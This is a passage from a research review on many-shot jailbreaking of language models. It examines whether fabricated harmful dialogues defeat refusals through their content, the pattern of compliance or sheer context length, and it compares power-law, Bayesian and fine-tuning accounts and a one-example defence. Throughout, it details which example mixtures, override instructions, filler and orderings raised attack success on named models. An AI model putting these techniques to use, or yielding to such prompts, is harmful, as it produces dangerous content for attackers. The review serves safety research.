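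The zeros for GPT-4o are surprising because GPT-4 did so badly with only 20 examples in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. A long run of harmful questions may now make a model more likely to refuse. *To Survive, I Must Defect* (2025) found that adding harmful examples sometimes reduced the success rate on GPT-4o mini, a smaller related model, to below the rate with no attack. Its tentative explanation is that many harmful examples in one prompt trigger the model's safety training more strongly. Tan and colleagues saw a similar reversal with refusal-suppression rules on some newer models, so developers may have trained models to recognise both attacks.

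Alternatively, a filter around the model may have blocked the prompt or the answer. Anthropic, for instance, says it designed safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 to block potentially risky exchanges about cybersecurity. The zeros therefore show that this form of the attack failed against these systems, but not that fabricated examples no longer influence the underlying models. Results on open models such as Llama 3.1 are better evidence on that point.

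The zeros also apply only to the numbers of examples tested. GPT-4's rate rose from 1% to 46% when the number of examples went from 5 to 10, and Claude 2.0's stayed near zero until 16 or 32. A current model with a million-token context window can fit far more than 256 examples, but it is uncertain whether the extra examples would make the attack more effective, since the curves for several 2024 models flattened well before 256.

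For more recent models, the evidence is less direct. *AI Security Leaderboard* (August 2026) searched for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. It found many on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whether the search was random or guided by experts. It also found none on the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This suggests that the strongest deployed systems, including those from the developer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, have become much harder to jailbreak. Demonstration attacks may still work on them, however. An attack that succeeded on 68.5% of requests in every area, the average rate that He and Li measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5, would not count as universal.

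## Does the effect come from harmful content, from the pattern or from length?

A fabricated dialogue adds harmful text to the prompt, shows an assistant repeatedly complying, and makes the prompt longer. The attacks described so far changed all three at once, so any of them could be weakening refusals. The harmful text might supply material that the model reuses, or make harmful language more likely in general. The repeated compliance might be a pattern that the model continues. Or safety training might be less effective in a long context, whatever the context contains.

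Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one feature of the prompt and keeping the others. Using examples on a different topic removes the information the model would need for its answer. Using benign examples removes the harmful content but keeps the pattern of compliance and the length, and using meaningless text keeps only the length.

### What examples convey in ordinary tasks

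In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested what language models take from examples. They gave 16 labelled examples of tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence to 12 models, including GPT-3, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and most of the models still did much better than with no examples.

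Other changes usually hurt performance more. Swapping the example sentences for unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. The models could already do the task, and the examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of input to expect, which answers were possible and how the two were laid out.

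If attacks work in a similar way, the invented answers only have to show what kind of reply follows what kind of question, and needn't be accurate or useful. The analogy is loose, though, because these models had no safety tuning, the answers were short labels, and performance barely improved after eight examples, whereas the attack on Claude 2.0 kept getting more effective with far longer prompts.

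### Examples on a different topic

Anil and colleagues tested whether the examples have to match the request. If so, the attack would be of limited use, because an attacker who wants dangerous knowledge usually can't write examples that contain it. The researchers put three kinds of examples in front of requests from their "deception" category.

When the target questions were about deception, examples drawn only from the "discrimination" category failed, but examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as the baseline of deception examples. The same pattern held for most of the categories tested.

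This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model copies harmful information, because the successful mixture contained no examples from the category of the request. Including just any harmful text in the prompt is not enough either, since the discrimination examples were also harmful.

A better explanation is that the model generalises about as far as the examples allow. A run of answers about discrimination is consistent with an assistant that has dropped its rules on that subject alone. Answers on many forbidden subjects are hard to explain that way, and an assistant that answers forbidden questions in general becomes the simpler reading. The learned pattern is therefore abstract enough to cross topics, but only if the examples are varied. (The mixture might also have worked because it included some category close to deception. That is less likely to explain the result across most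 categories.)

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* reports, in contrast, that mixing topics had no consistent advantage over using a single topic. With prompts of about 128,000 tokens, Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 87% of requests after mixed harmful examples and with between 46% and 96% after examples on one topic. But the prompts also included an explicit instruction to drop safeguards. That instruction applied to every topic, so the examples had less to add.

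### Benign examples of compliance

At its most abstract, the pattern the model learns might be only that the assistant answers whatever the user asks. Benign examples would then work as well as harmful ones.

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested this with 4 to 128 examples, presented as earlier turns of the conversation. They varied the share of harmful examples from none to all and followed the examples with one of 1,404 harmful requests. They tried each request with two different draws of examples. A classifier counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance.

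At a given number of examples, compliance generally rose with the share of examples that were harmful on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B. A compliant answer to a harmful request clearly had more effect on these three models than a compliant answer to a harmless one. Examples of any kind had hardly any effect on GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI.

The comparison is most striking for Llama 3.1, which complied with 33.8% of the requests when given no examples. The table shows how much that rate changed after 64 examples.

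| Harmful examples | Benign examples | Change in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | −10.5 points |
| 32 | 32 | +7.0 points |
| 48 | 16 | +17.0 points |

Each row has the same number of compliant answers, but the first mixture made the model refuse more often than it did with no examples. Neither length nor a general habit of compliance can explain the increase.

Dai and Patel also fixed the number of harmful examples, added benign ones, and fitted the equation

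log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ log(Nₕ + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

where P is the probability of compliance, Nₕ the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of benign ones. If benign examples make no difference, β₂ is zero. It came out at −0.20 for Gemma, −0.18 for Llama, +0.03 for GPT-OSS and indistinguishable from zero for OLMo. On Gemma, this means that adding 31 benign examples roughly halves the odds of compliance, even though it makes the prompt longer.

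The benign examples may have differed from the harmful ones in style, subject or length, so the researchers repeated the test with harmless questions on sensitive subjects and with harmless rewrites of the harmful requests that kept their sentence structure and approximate length. The share of harmful examples had much the same effect with both. The effect apparently depended on whether the assistant had complied with a request that was really harmful.

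The order of the examples also mattered. With 32 examples of each kind, putting the harmful ones last instead of first raised compliance by about 35 points on Gemma, 19 on Llama and 13 on OLMo. Reordering changes neither the prompt's content nor its length, so something about the sequence must affect the model.

Models can also copy the surface form of the examples without complying. When every invented answer began with "Answer:", Llama began 87% of its refusals the same way, while Gemma almost never did. Copying a format and ceasing to refuse are evidently separate effects, at least in these two models.

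Training seems to affect how general the pattern is. In an intermediate version of OLMo with instruction tuning but no preference tuning, benign examples raised compliance with harmful requests (β₂ was +0.09). The effect disappeared after preference tuning. Models may pick up a general habit of compliance before training has taught them to treat harmful requests as a separate case. This evidence comes from a single model family.

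Two other studies are consistent with this. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) covers models that take both images and text, including GPT-5.4, and reports that attack success rose with the share of harmful examples on every model. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) had models answer one harmless factual question before asking them for a contested opinion. This lowered compliance on all nine models tested, by between 4 and 35 points. The requests weren't harmful, so the result is only indirectly relevant, but it does show that answering a single question first doesn't make current models more compliant.

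### Filling the context with anything at all

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* provides the main evidence that the effect comes from length. The study used 50 harmful requests that models had refused under a neutral instruction. It filled prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens with different kinds of text, ran each test with several random orderings and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

All the comparisons between kinds of filler used prompts that opened with an explicit instruction to drop safeguards, so they tested a hybrid attack. The researchers tested a neutral instruction only with harmful examples. With 8 to 64 examples, success rates were 0% to 2% on all six models. With 512, the rate rose to 92% on Qwen 2.5 7B, 78% on Llama 3.1 70B, 22% on Qwen 2.5 14B and 4% on Qwen 2.5 72B, and stayed at zero on Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

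The table shows success rates under the override instruction with the context filled to about 128,000 tokens. The essays are by the investor Paul Graham, and the meaningless text is the scrambled Latin designers use as a placeholder.

| Filler | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 35% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Harmful exchanges | 87% | 14% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 85% |
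| Benign exchanges | 71% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 33% |
| One harmful exchange, repeated | 4% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 79% |
| One benign exchange, repeated | 8% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 1% | 85% |
| Essays | 68% | 16% | 9% | 9% | 0% | 15% |
| Meaningless exchanges | 10% | 12% | 3% | 5% | 4% | 76% |
| Meaningless prose | 18% | 27% | 7% | 7% | 5% | 95% |

The bottom right figure is a serious problem for any account based on a pattern. Meaningless prose raised Llama 70B's rate from about 3% to 95%, higher than harmful examples did, even though it contains no questions, answers or assistant, and so no compliance for the model to continue. If meaningless prose can do this, the success of harmful examples on the same model at the same length doesn't show that the model learned anything from them.

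The researchers conclude that context length is the main factor. Their best evidence is a test in which they varied the length of the harmful examples. On Qwen 7B, attacks with 128 examples succeeded 92% of the time when the examples filled the whole context, 4% when they took up a quarter of it and 2% when they took up a sixteenth. The number of examples was the same each time, so it can't explain the difference. On Llama 70B, however, the corresponding rates were 88%, 4% and 68%, so success did not rise steadily with length.

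The full-length results don't support a general effect of length either. With the fillers in the table, only Qwen 7B and Llama 70B became much more compliant. Qwen 14B became less compliant with all of them, and the other three models rose by about three points at most, which is one or two requests out of 50. But harmful examples on a single topic, in prompts of about the same length, raised Qwen 14B's rate to between 57% and 72% on five of six topics. Length alone can't explain why that model became more compliant after those examples but not after harmful examples on mixed topics. Qwen 7B complied after varied, meaningful text, harmful or not, but rarely after repetition or nonsense. Llama 70B, by contrast, complied after nonsense and repetition but seldom after essays.

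With essays, the attack's success rate on Llama 70B peaked at 91% with about 8,000 tokens and fell to 15% at full length. On Llama 70B and Qwen 7B, the success rate of mixed harmful examples jumped when the context doubled for the last time, to the longest the models support. This looks more like a breakdown at that limit than safety training weakening steadily.

The researchers didn't test the meaningless filler with a neutral instruction, so its effect alone is also unclear. It may have helped the model to follow the override instruction, for example by making the prompt unlike anything in safety training, which would be a case of mismatched generalisation.

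### Can length explain short attacks?

The same study seems to offer some support for a filler effect in much shorter prompts. The next table gives its results for eight exchanges, totaling about 2,000 tokens, again under the override instruction.

| Filler | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 35% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Harmful exchanges | 9% | 29% | 4% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
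| Benign exchanges | 8% | 58% | 26% | 20% | 22% | 90% |
| Meaningless exchanges | 18% | 72% | 15% | 26% | 40% | 61% |

Eight harmful exchanges did almost nothing here, while harmless or meaningless ones often had a large effect. The three kinds of filler were about equally long, so length can't explain why Llama 70B's rate was 4% with one kind and 90% with another. A single benign exchange, a few hundred tokens at most, raised that model's rate from 3% to 83%, so the effect didn't require a long context.

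The override instruction probably matters a great deal. A helpful answer after it may suggest that the assistant has accepted the new rules, whereas a harmful exchange may trigger training against this kind of attack. Some evidence supports the second guess. Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to benign ones before instruction tuning, and more vulnerable to benign ones afterwards.

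None of this explains how a short demonstration attack works without such an instruction. Wei and colleagues' attack on Llama 2 7B worked with ten examples, which fit into a context window of about 4,000 tokens. In Dai and Patel's comparisons, which used 4 to 128 examples, benign text of similar length lowered compliance or left it roughly unchanged on most models.

The zeros under the neutral instruction remain a puzzle, because Ma and colleagues got Llama 3.1 8B to comply with 45% of requests after 64 harmful examples. Part of the gap must arise because Ma and colleagues allowed three tries, and because *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* kept only requests that models had refused. The paper's examples may matter too. Most came from public datasets, and the paper suggests that an attack may need harmful material the model hasn't seen before.

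Length without a jailbreak has no consistent effect on refusals. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 random tokens after the task description. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's started at about 80% and fell to 10% according to the abstract, but by half according to the results section. GPT-5 refused at a high rate at every length tested. Grok 4 Fast's lower refusal rate doesn't mean it did more harm, because at 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete harmless tasks either.

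### Editing the earlier turns

Another kind of test keeps the final request fixed and edits the conversation before it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, using conversations in which a model had eventually complied. Removing earlier turns reduced compliance, and shuffling the turns reduced it substantially. Inserting a refusal also reduced compliance, most strongly when the refusal came late in the conversation or replaced the opening turn.

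The truncation result fits every explanation, since a shorter history contains less harmful text, less compliance and fewer tokens. The inserted refusal is better evidence because it interrupts the run of compliance without shortening the context, and length alone would not predict a fall. Wei and colleagues' finding that examples of refusal can protect a model supports the same conclusion, because the harmful questions stay in the prompt while the answers change. The shuffling result applies less well to many-shot jailbreaking, where the examples are separate and already in random order, whereas each turn in Li and colleagues' conversations built on the one before.

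A refusal in the conversation history doesn't always make another refusal more likely. Jordan had models refuse an extreme request for an opinion and then asked for a milder version. Claude Opus 5 complied with the milder request 29% of the time when asked directly and 66% of the time after its own refusal. Three other Claude models also became more compliant, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 became less compliant. Some models may treat the milder request as reasonable because they have just refused a more extreme one. This setup differs from a demonstration attack, where the final request is no milder than the earlier ones. But it shows that models respond to how earlier turns relate to the new request, not just to whether those turns contain a refusal.

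### Which explanation fits which length

For attacks with about 8 to 128 examples, the pattern of complying with varied harmful requests best explains the effect. Harmful content matters because it marks the requests as ones the assistant would normally refuse. The examples don't have to answer the final request or even be about the same subject.

The evidence is thinner between that length and roughly 100,000 tokens. Claude 2.0's rate of harmful answers climbed steadily in prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, but Anil and colleagues didn't report a comparison with filler of the same length. The steady climb favours the explanation that the pattern's effect builds up with each example. A breakdown would more likely show up as a sudden jump, like Qwen 7B's under the neutral instruction, from 10% with 256 examples to 92% with 512.

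Length probably contributes to the effect on some models when the prompt is close to the maximum context. At such lengths, an attack that succeeds with harmful examples is weak evidence that the model learned from them, unless filler of equal length fails. He and Li did not test such filler for their attacks with 256 examples. Their result on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is less doubtful on this point than most, because the HarmBench attacks on it averaged only about 32,000 tokens, and at that length the pattern is still the better explanation.

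## Why does the effect grow with the number of examples?

Claude 2.0's rates of harmful answers were still climbing after 200 examples, whereas a person reading an invented transcript would notice the pattern of compliance within a few exchanges. A theory of demonstration attacks has to explain this slow increase and ideally predict how many more examples an attacker needs when the model is better defended.

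Researchers have described this growth as a power law, as a gradual change of belief, and as a temporary kind of fine-tuning. All three descriptions could be true at once, because the first covers the shape of the curve, the second what the model infers, and the third how it computes the result.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the average negative log-probability of a compliant answer, which falls as the attack gets stronger, followed the formula

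−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples and E is the average. C sets how high the curve starts, and therefore how hard the attack is with few examples. The exponent α sets how quickly the value falls as examples are added, and K is the value the curve approaches as their number grows. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, where C determines the intercept and α the slope.

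The table works through a case with invented numbers, K = 0 and α = 0.5.

| Examples | Value if C = 10 | Value if C = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 64 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 256 | 0.63 | 1.25 |

A value of 2.5 corresponds to a probability of about 8%. With C = 10, the attacker needs 16 examples to reach it, and doubling C raises that number to 64. In general, doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α), so with α = 0.25 the attacker would need 16 times as many. Raising C therefore delays the attack without preventing it, whereas reducing α to zero would make added examples useless. In Anil and colleagues' tests, further safety training mostly raised C.

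They describe the intercept as the difficulty of the attack with no examples, which is slightly imprecise because the formula goes to infinity at n = 0. They also propose a bounded version, C·(1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + K, where n₀ is a constant. This version stays finite at n = 0 and fit the results on psychopathy questions well, even with few examples.

### What the formula fits

All five models that answered the psychopathy questions followed a power law once the prompt contained enough examples. On Claude 2.0, the four categories of harmful requests had similar exponents despite their very different content.

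For harmful requests, however, the measure adds up the log-probabilities of every token in a long answer. The plotted values lie between roughly 400 and 560, far above those in the worked case. A higher chance of complying can explain only a small part of these values, since even a rise from one in a million to certainty would lower the value by only 13.8. Any further fall must come from better prediction of the answer's wording. The examples improve that prediction too, because Anil and colleagues generated them in the same way as the test answers.

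The exponents for harmful requests may thus reflect how the model learns a writing style as much as how it stops refusing. The personality questions avoid this problem because each answer is a single word. Agarwal (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, similarly warns that, on ordinary tasks, how well a model predicts the next token is a limited guide to how well it performs with many examples.

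Harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues tested the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0 with examples from six question sets covering subjects such as trivia, logic and common sense, and found power laws on all six. In their plain-language summary, they suggest that this is a general property of in-context learning. If the same circuits are responsible in both cases, it may be hard to block the attack without damaging useful learning. But a shared type of curve is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since unrelated processes can produce power laws.

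### Format and model size

In the test where Claude 2.0 learned to insult users, Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes moved the intercept substantially but hardly affected the slope. If anything, they made the attack more effective, possibly because the altered prompts looked unlike the conversations used in safety training. The questions in this test were harmless, so the result is less certain to hold for refusals of harmful requests.

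The researchers also examined how the model processes strange labels, using its activations, the vectors of numbers that represent the text at a given layer and token position. From 1,000 ordinary conversations, they computed the average difference between the activations at user labels and at assistant labels. They then replaced the labels in other conversations with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the activations at these words came to match the roles the words stood for. After that, later examples can act much as they would with ordinary labels, which would explain why the slope barely changes.

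Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so each added example had more effect. However, the paper's appendix reports that a different formula accurately fit an older family of models on two sets of harmless questions, one about common misconceptions and one of school mathematics. That formula uses the same exponent for all model sizes and adds a floor that is lower for larger models.

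A high floor can make the exponent look lower than it is. With C = 10, α = 0.5 and no floor, the value falls from 10 to 2.5 between 1 and 16 examples. With a floor of 5, it falls from 15 to 7.5, and a straight line through those two points on a log-log plot gives an exponent of only 0.25. Larger models might therefore seem to learn faster only because their floor is lower. But a lower floor can't fully explain the difference, because the formula with a single exponent failed on the psychopathy questions.

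### A model based on induction heads

The power law describes how the effect grows, but not why. To find a possible cause, Anil and colleagues analysed a simplified model based on induction heads. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repetitions by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it.

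In the simplified model, early layers first collect the information in each example at its last token. A single attention head then reads those tokens with equal weight and passes on the average

hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

where vᵢ is what the head reads from example i. The remaining layers combine this average with the final request and produce the answer. The ordinary continuation of a repeated sequence is a special case.

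Individual examples differ, so the average of a few is a noisy estimate of v, the average over all possible examples. The variance of the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Suppose f gives the attack's chance of success for any value of the average. When Anil and colleagues expand f around v, the first-order term vanishes because the noise is zero on average. The second-order term leaves

average success with n examples ≈ f(v) + c/n

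where c depends on the curvature of f and on how much the examples vary. This is a power law with an exponent of 1.

The derivation leaves a lot open. It does not fix the sign of c, so success could fall towards its limit instead of rising. It also gives the same exponent for every model and task. And 1/n shrinks quickly: if the formula held from the first example onwards, 94% of the total change would have happened by the sixteenth. Most of the rise on Claude 2.0 came after that point. (Strictly, the approximation applies only when n is large.)

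Anil and colleagues mention a second possible source of the same law, which fits the slow rise better. Some of the head's attention goes to the marker at the start of the text, and this share shrinks as examples are added. If the marker gets s times as much attention as one example, its share with n examples is s/(n + s). With s = 1, the marker gets half of the attention after one example and a tenth after nine. With s = 100, its share falls to half only after 100 examples. The examples' influence would then grow slowly over the same range in which the attack gets stronger. Anil and colleagues left tests of both mechanisms in real models to future work.

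### Updating a belief about the task

A model might also need many examples because it initially assigns a high probability to the assistant refusing. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) treats in-context learning as inference about which task a text comes from. In this account, the model starts with a prior probability for each task and updates it by Bayes' theorem after every example.

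In the simplest case there are two possibilities, an assistant that complies with harmful requests and one that refuses them. If each example is r times as likely under the first as under the second, then

odds of compliance after n examples = prior odds × rⁿ

Suppose the prior probability of compliance is 0.001 and r = 2, so each example doubles the odds of compliance. The odds become even after about ten examples. If safety tuning makes the prior ten times lower, the attacker needs only about 3.3 more examples, because log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3.

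| Examples | Compliance if prior is 0.001 | Compliance if prior is 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 51% | 9% |
| 15 | 97% | 77% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.1% |

The probability stays low, climbs steeply and then levels off. An observer who tried only five examples might conclude that the model was safe.

Arora and colleagues' full law for two tasks is

P(next example) = [ρ₁·P₁^(κn+1) + ρ₂·P₂^(κn+1)] / [ρ₁·P₁^(κn) + ρ₂·P₂^(κn)]

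The priors of the two tasks are ρ₁ and ρ₂. P₁ is the probability of an example under the task it comes from, and P₂ is its probability under the other task. The efficiency κ lets an example count for more or less than one full update. As the number of examples grows, the predicted probability approaches P₁, its upper limit. The derivation assumes that all the examples are identical, which is a strong simplification because the attack works better with varied examples.

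### How well does the Bayesian law fit?

Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial text from five known random sources. They then fitted four formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve and used them to predict the rest. The Bayesian law had the lowest error, at 4.9% of the average value, against 6.2% for the power law. When they fitted the first 10% instead, the power law was more accurate on the three largest of the five models.

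On real models, the four formulas performed about equally well. Across seven tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six sets of questions, all four had an average error between 16.0% and 16.8%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

These averages obscure the Bayesian law's poor results on harmful requests, the task that matters most here. Its error was at most 11% of the average value on personality questions, but on harmful requests from HarmBench it ranged from 19% on Llama 3.1 8B to over 120% on Gemma 2B. The score for harmful requests also measured only the probability that the model would begin with one particular three-word phrase, so it missed compliance in any other wording.

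The law is attractive mainly because its parameters can be interpreted. Arora and colleagues used them to compare the pretrained and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They found that tuning lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but that enough examples still raised this probability to a high level. They conclude that tuning changed the prior but not how easily the model learned the behaviour from examples.

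The fitted values in their appendix are less tidy.

| Fitted quantity | Pretrained | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency κ, harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Efficiency κ, psychopathy questions | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| Ceiling P₁, harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Ceiling P₁, psychopathy questions | about 0.6 | about 1.0 |

After tuning, the efficiency more than doubled on harmful requests and fell by more than half on psychopathy questions. The two columns would be about the same if tuning had changed only the prior. The speed of learning depends on both the efficiency and the ratio of P₁ to P₂. The ceiling on harmful requests is also lower after tuning. Even if the examples shifted the tuned model entirely towards complying, it would use the expected opening only 39% of the time. Tuning may have weakened the harmful behaviour, or it may only have changed how the model begins its answers.

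The comparison supports a more limited conclusion, that tuning did not stop examples from bringing harmful behaviour back, and it covers just one pair of models. In the experiments with artificial text, small amounts of training on one favoured source mainly shifted the priors, while a form of preference tuning also changed what the models had learned about each source.

### Mixed examples and activation steering

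*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* extends the Bayesian account to mixed prompts. It gives the logarithm of the odds as

prior + evidence from harmful examples − evidence from benign ones − overlap among harmful ones

The benign term fits Dai and Patel's finding that benign examples lowered compliance on Llama and Gemma, though they made no measurable difference on OLMo. The overlap term could explain why examples only about discrimination failed to make Claude 2.0 deceptive. But the formula counts overlap for every pair of examples, and 100 examples make 4,950 pairs. If all pairs on one topic overlapped equally, the penalty would eventually outgrow the evidence, and adding more harmful examples would then make the model safer.

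As evidence for just two modes, safe and harmful, the paper reports that two clusters described the activations of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model better than one, three or four. The activations could also form two clusters because some replies are refusals and others are answers, whether or not the model updates beliefs by Bayes' theorem.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* by using activation steering as well as changing the prompt. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it runs. Bigelow and colleagues made each vector by subtracting the average activations for one kind of text from those for another. Other researchers have used the same technique to control refusals.

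Their main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and yes-or-no questions about five suppressed personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. They varied the number of examples N and the steering strength m, and fitted the equation

log-odds of the persona's answer = b + a·m + g·N^(1−d)

Here b is the prior, a is the effect of steering, and g is the evidence from examples. The discount d makes each added example count for less. If d is zero, every example counts equally, as in the simple Bayesian case.

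The equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the observed probabilities. It also predicted the crossover point, the number of examples at which the persona's answer became the more likely one (correlation 0.97). Steering towards the persona shifted the learning curve to the left, so fewer examples were enough. Near the crossover point, a small change in either the steering or the number of examples could produce a large change in behaviour.

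Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior and examples as evidence. The fit doesn't establish this because the two terms are added together, so steering would have the same effect on the answers if it acted as extra evidence. Their theoretical reason for the interpretation is that steering works regardless of the input.

The result also has practical limits. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and very strong steering broke the pattern. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. Choosing between "yes" and "no" is also very different from writing a detailed answer to a harmful request.

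### Does every example count equally?

Bigelow and colleagues added the discount d because earlier work, including the power law, had shown diminishing returns, not because it follows from Bayes' theorem. The value of d makes a big difference to how well safety tuning protects a model. With a prior of 0.001 and a first example twice as likely under compliance, the crossover comes at about 10 examples if d = 0 and about 100 if d = 0.5. Lowering the prior tenfold then adds 3.3 examples if d = 0 and 77 if d = 0.5.

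The results on Claude 2.0 suggest that later examples count for much less than earlier ones. Anil and colleagues' rates for deceptive requests imply that the odds of a harmful answer grew 3.6-fold between 16 and 32 examples, 2.6-fold between 32 and 64, and 1.8-fold between 64 and 128. If every example had counted equally, the odds would have grown 13-fold in the second step and 170-fold in the third.

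However, an average can rise slowly even if the model switches abruptly on each request. Some requests may need 20 examples and others 200. The gradual curve would then reflect how much the requests vary, and the evidence from each example might not diminish at all. Bigelow and colleagues point out that their equation, too, fits averages better than individual responses. Researchers could settle this by adding examples before one request at a time and recording how many it takes to change the answer.

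### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, propose that reading harmful examples has the same effect as briefly training the model on them. In real fine-tuning, each example yields a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the loss (here, the negative log-probability of the harmful answer). One training step on N examples changes the weights from θ to

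θ′ = θ − (η/N)·(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

where gᵢ is the gradient for example i and η is the step size. If the step is small, the activation Z for a new request changes approximately in a straight line:

Z(θ′) ≈ Z(θ) − (η/N)·J·(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

J contains the rate at which Z changes with each weight. The harmful examples set the direction in which the activation moves. According to this account, the prompt moves it in the same direction without changing any weights.

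To connect prompts with weights, Chen and colleagues use an earlier result about what context does inside a transformer. Its simplest form takes a few lines. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. Without the examples the input is A, and with them it is A + D. The layer would give the same output for the original input A if its weights were W + U, where

U = W·D·Aᵀ / ‖A‖²

Multiplying U by A gives W·D, the difference the examples made. A change in context therefore has the same effect on this output as a particular change in weights.

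### Does the equivalence hold?

Chen and colleagues write that their expansion proves the link and call a model under attack "structurally isomorphic" to one fine-tuned on the same examples. The mathematics does not support this. The identity for U holds for any context, including a cake recipe or meaningless text, and U contains no gradient of any loss. The identity shows only that examples act like some change in weights, but the claim requires the particular change that training on harmful answers would produce. The straight-line formula assumes the link it is supposed to prove, because they define the activation under attack as the activation after a gradient step.

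The derivation also fails to explain why more examples have a larger effect. Because it divides by the number of examples, N, a hundred examples that all push equally in the same direction move the activation exactly as far as one. The effect would grow only if the step size η grew with N, and the derivation gives no reason for that. It also relies on a linear approximation, which is reliable only for small changes, whereas a successful attack turns a refusal into an answer.

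The experimental evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activation at the last token in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They plotted the activations in the two dimensions that captured most of the variation among harmful and harmless requests shown without examples. With one example, the activations lay among those for harmful requests. The activations moved steadily as examples were added, and with 16 they lay among those for harmless requests.

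This is useful evidence that the internal effect builds up gradually and in a consistent direction. But an activation has thousands of dimensions, and two points that overlap in a two-dimensional plot can be far apart in the others. The Bayesian account also predicts this drift, as the model's confidence that it should comply increases. To show a link with fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues would have needed to train a model on the same examples and check that its activations moved the same way.

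Crossing to the harmless side of the plot doesn't seem to be enough for compliance either. In Ma and colleagues' test, Qwen 2.5 7B still refused most requests after 16 examples. The examples and requests differed between the two studies, but if the boundary in the plot marked the point where refusals stop, the model should have complied much more often.

### A defence with one example

Chen and colleagues used their theory to design a defence called SafeEnd, which adds one invented exchange after the attacker's request. In it, a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant refuses. This exchange is meant to act as a training step in the opposite direction.

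The table shows success rates for many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench, with Llama-Guard-3 as the judge.

| Model | No defence | With SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The paper labels these as results with 32 examples, but elsewhere it gives 63.5% as Llama's rate with 64 examples and 39.5% as Qwen's with 256. The improvement is still large on both models, since Qwen's rate with 32 examples and no defence was 22%. With SafeEnd, success rates stayed low up to 256 examples. Scores on harmless tasks hardly changed, so the models could evidently still answer the question that came before the added exchange.

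The defence works well, but this is poor evidence for the theory behind it. According to Chen and colleagues, the refusal moves the activation of the harmful request back towards the region where the model refuses. Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so a token cannot affect the activations of tokens before it. An exchange placed after the request can therefore influence the reply, but not the request's own activation.

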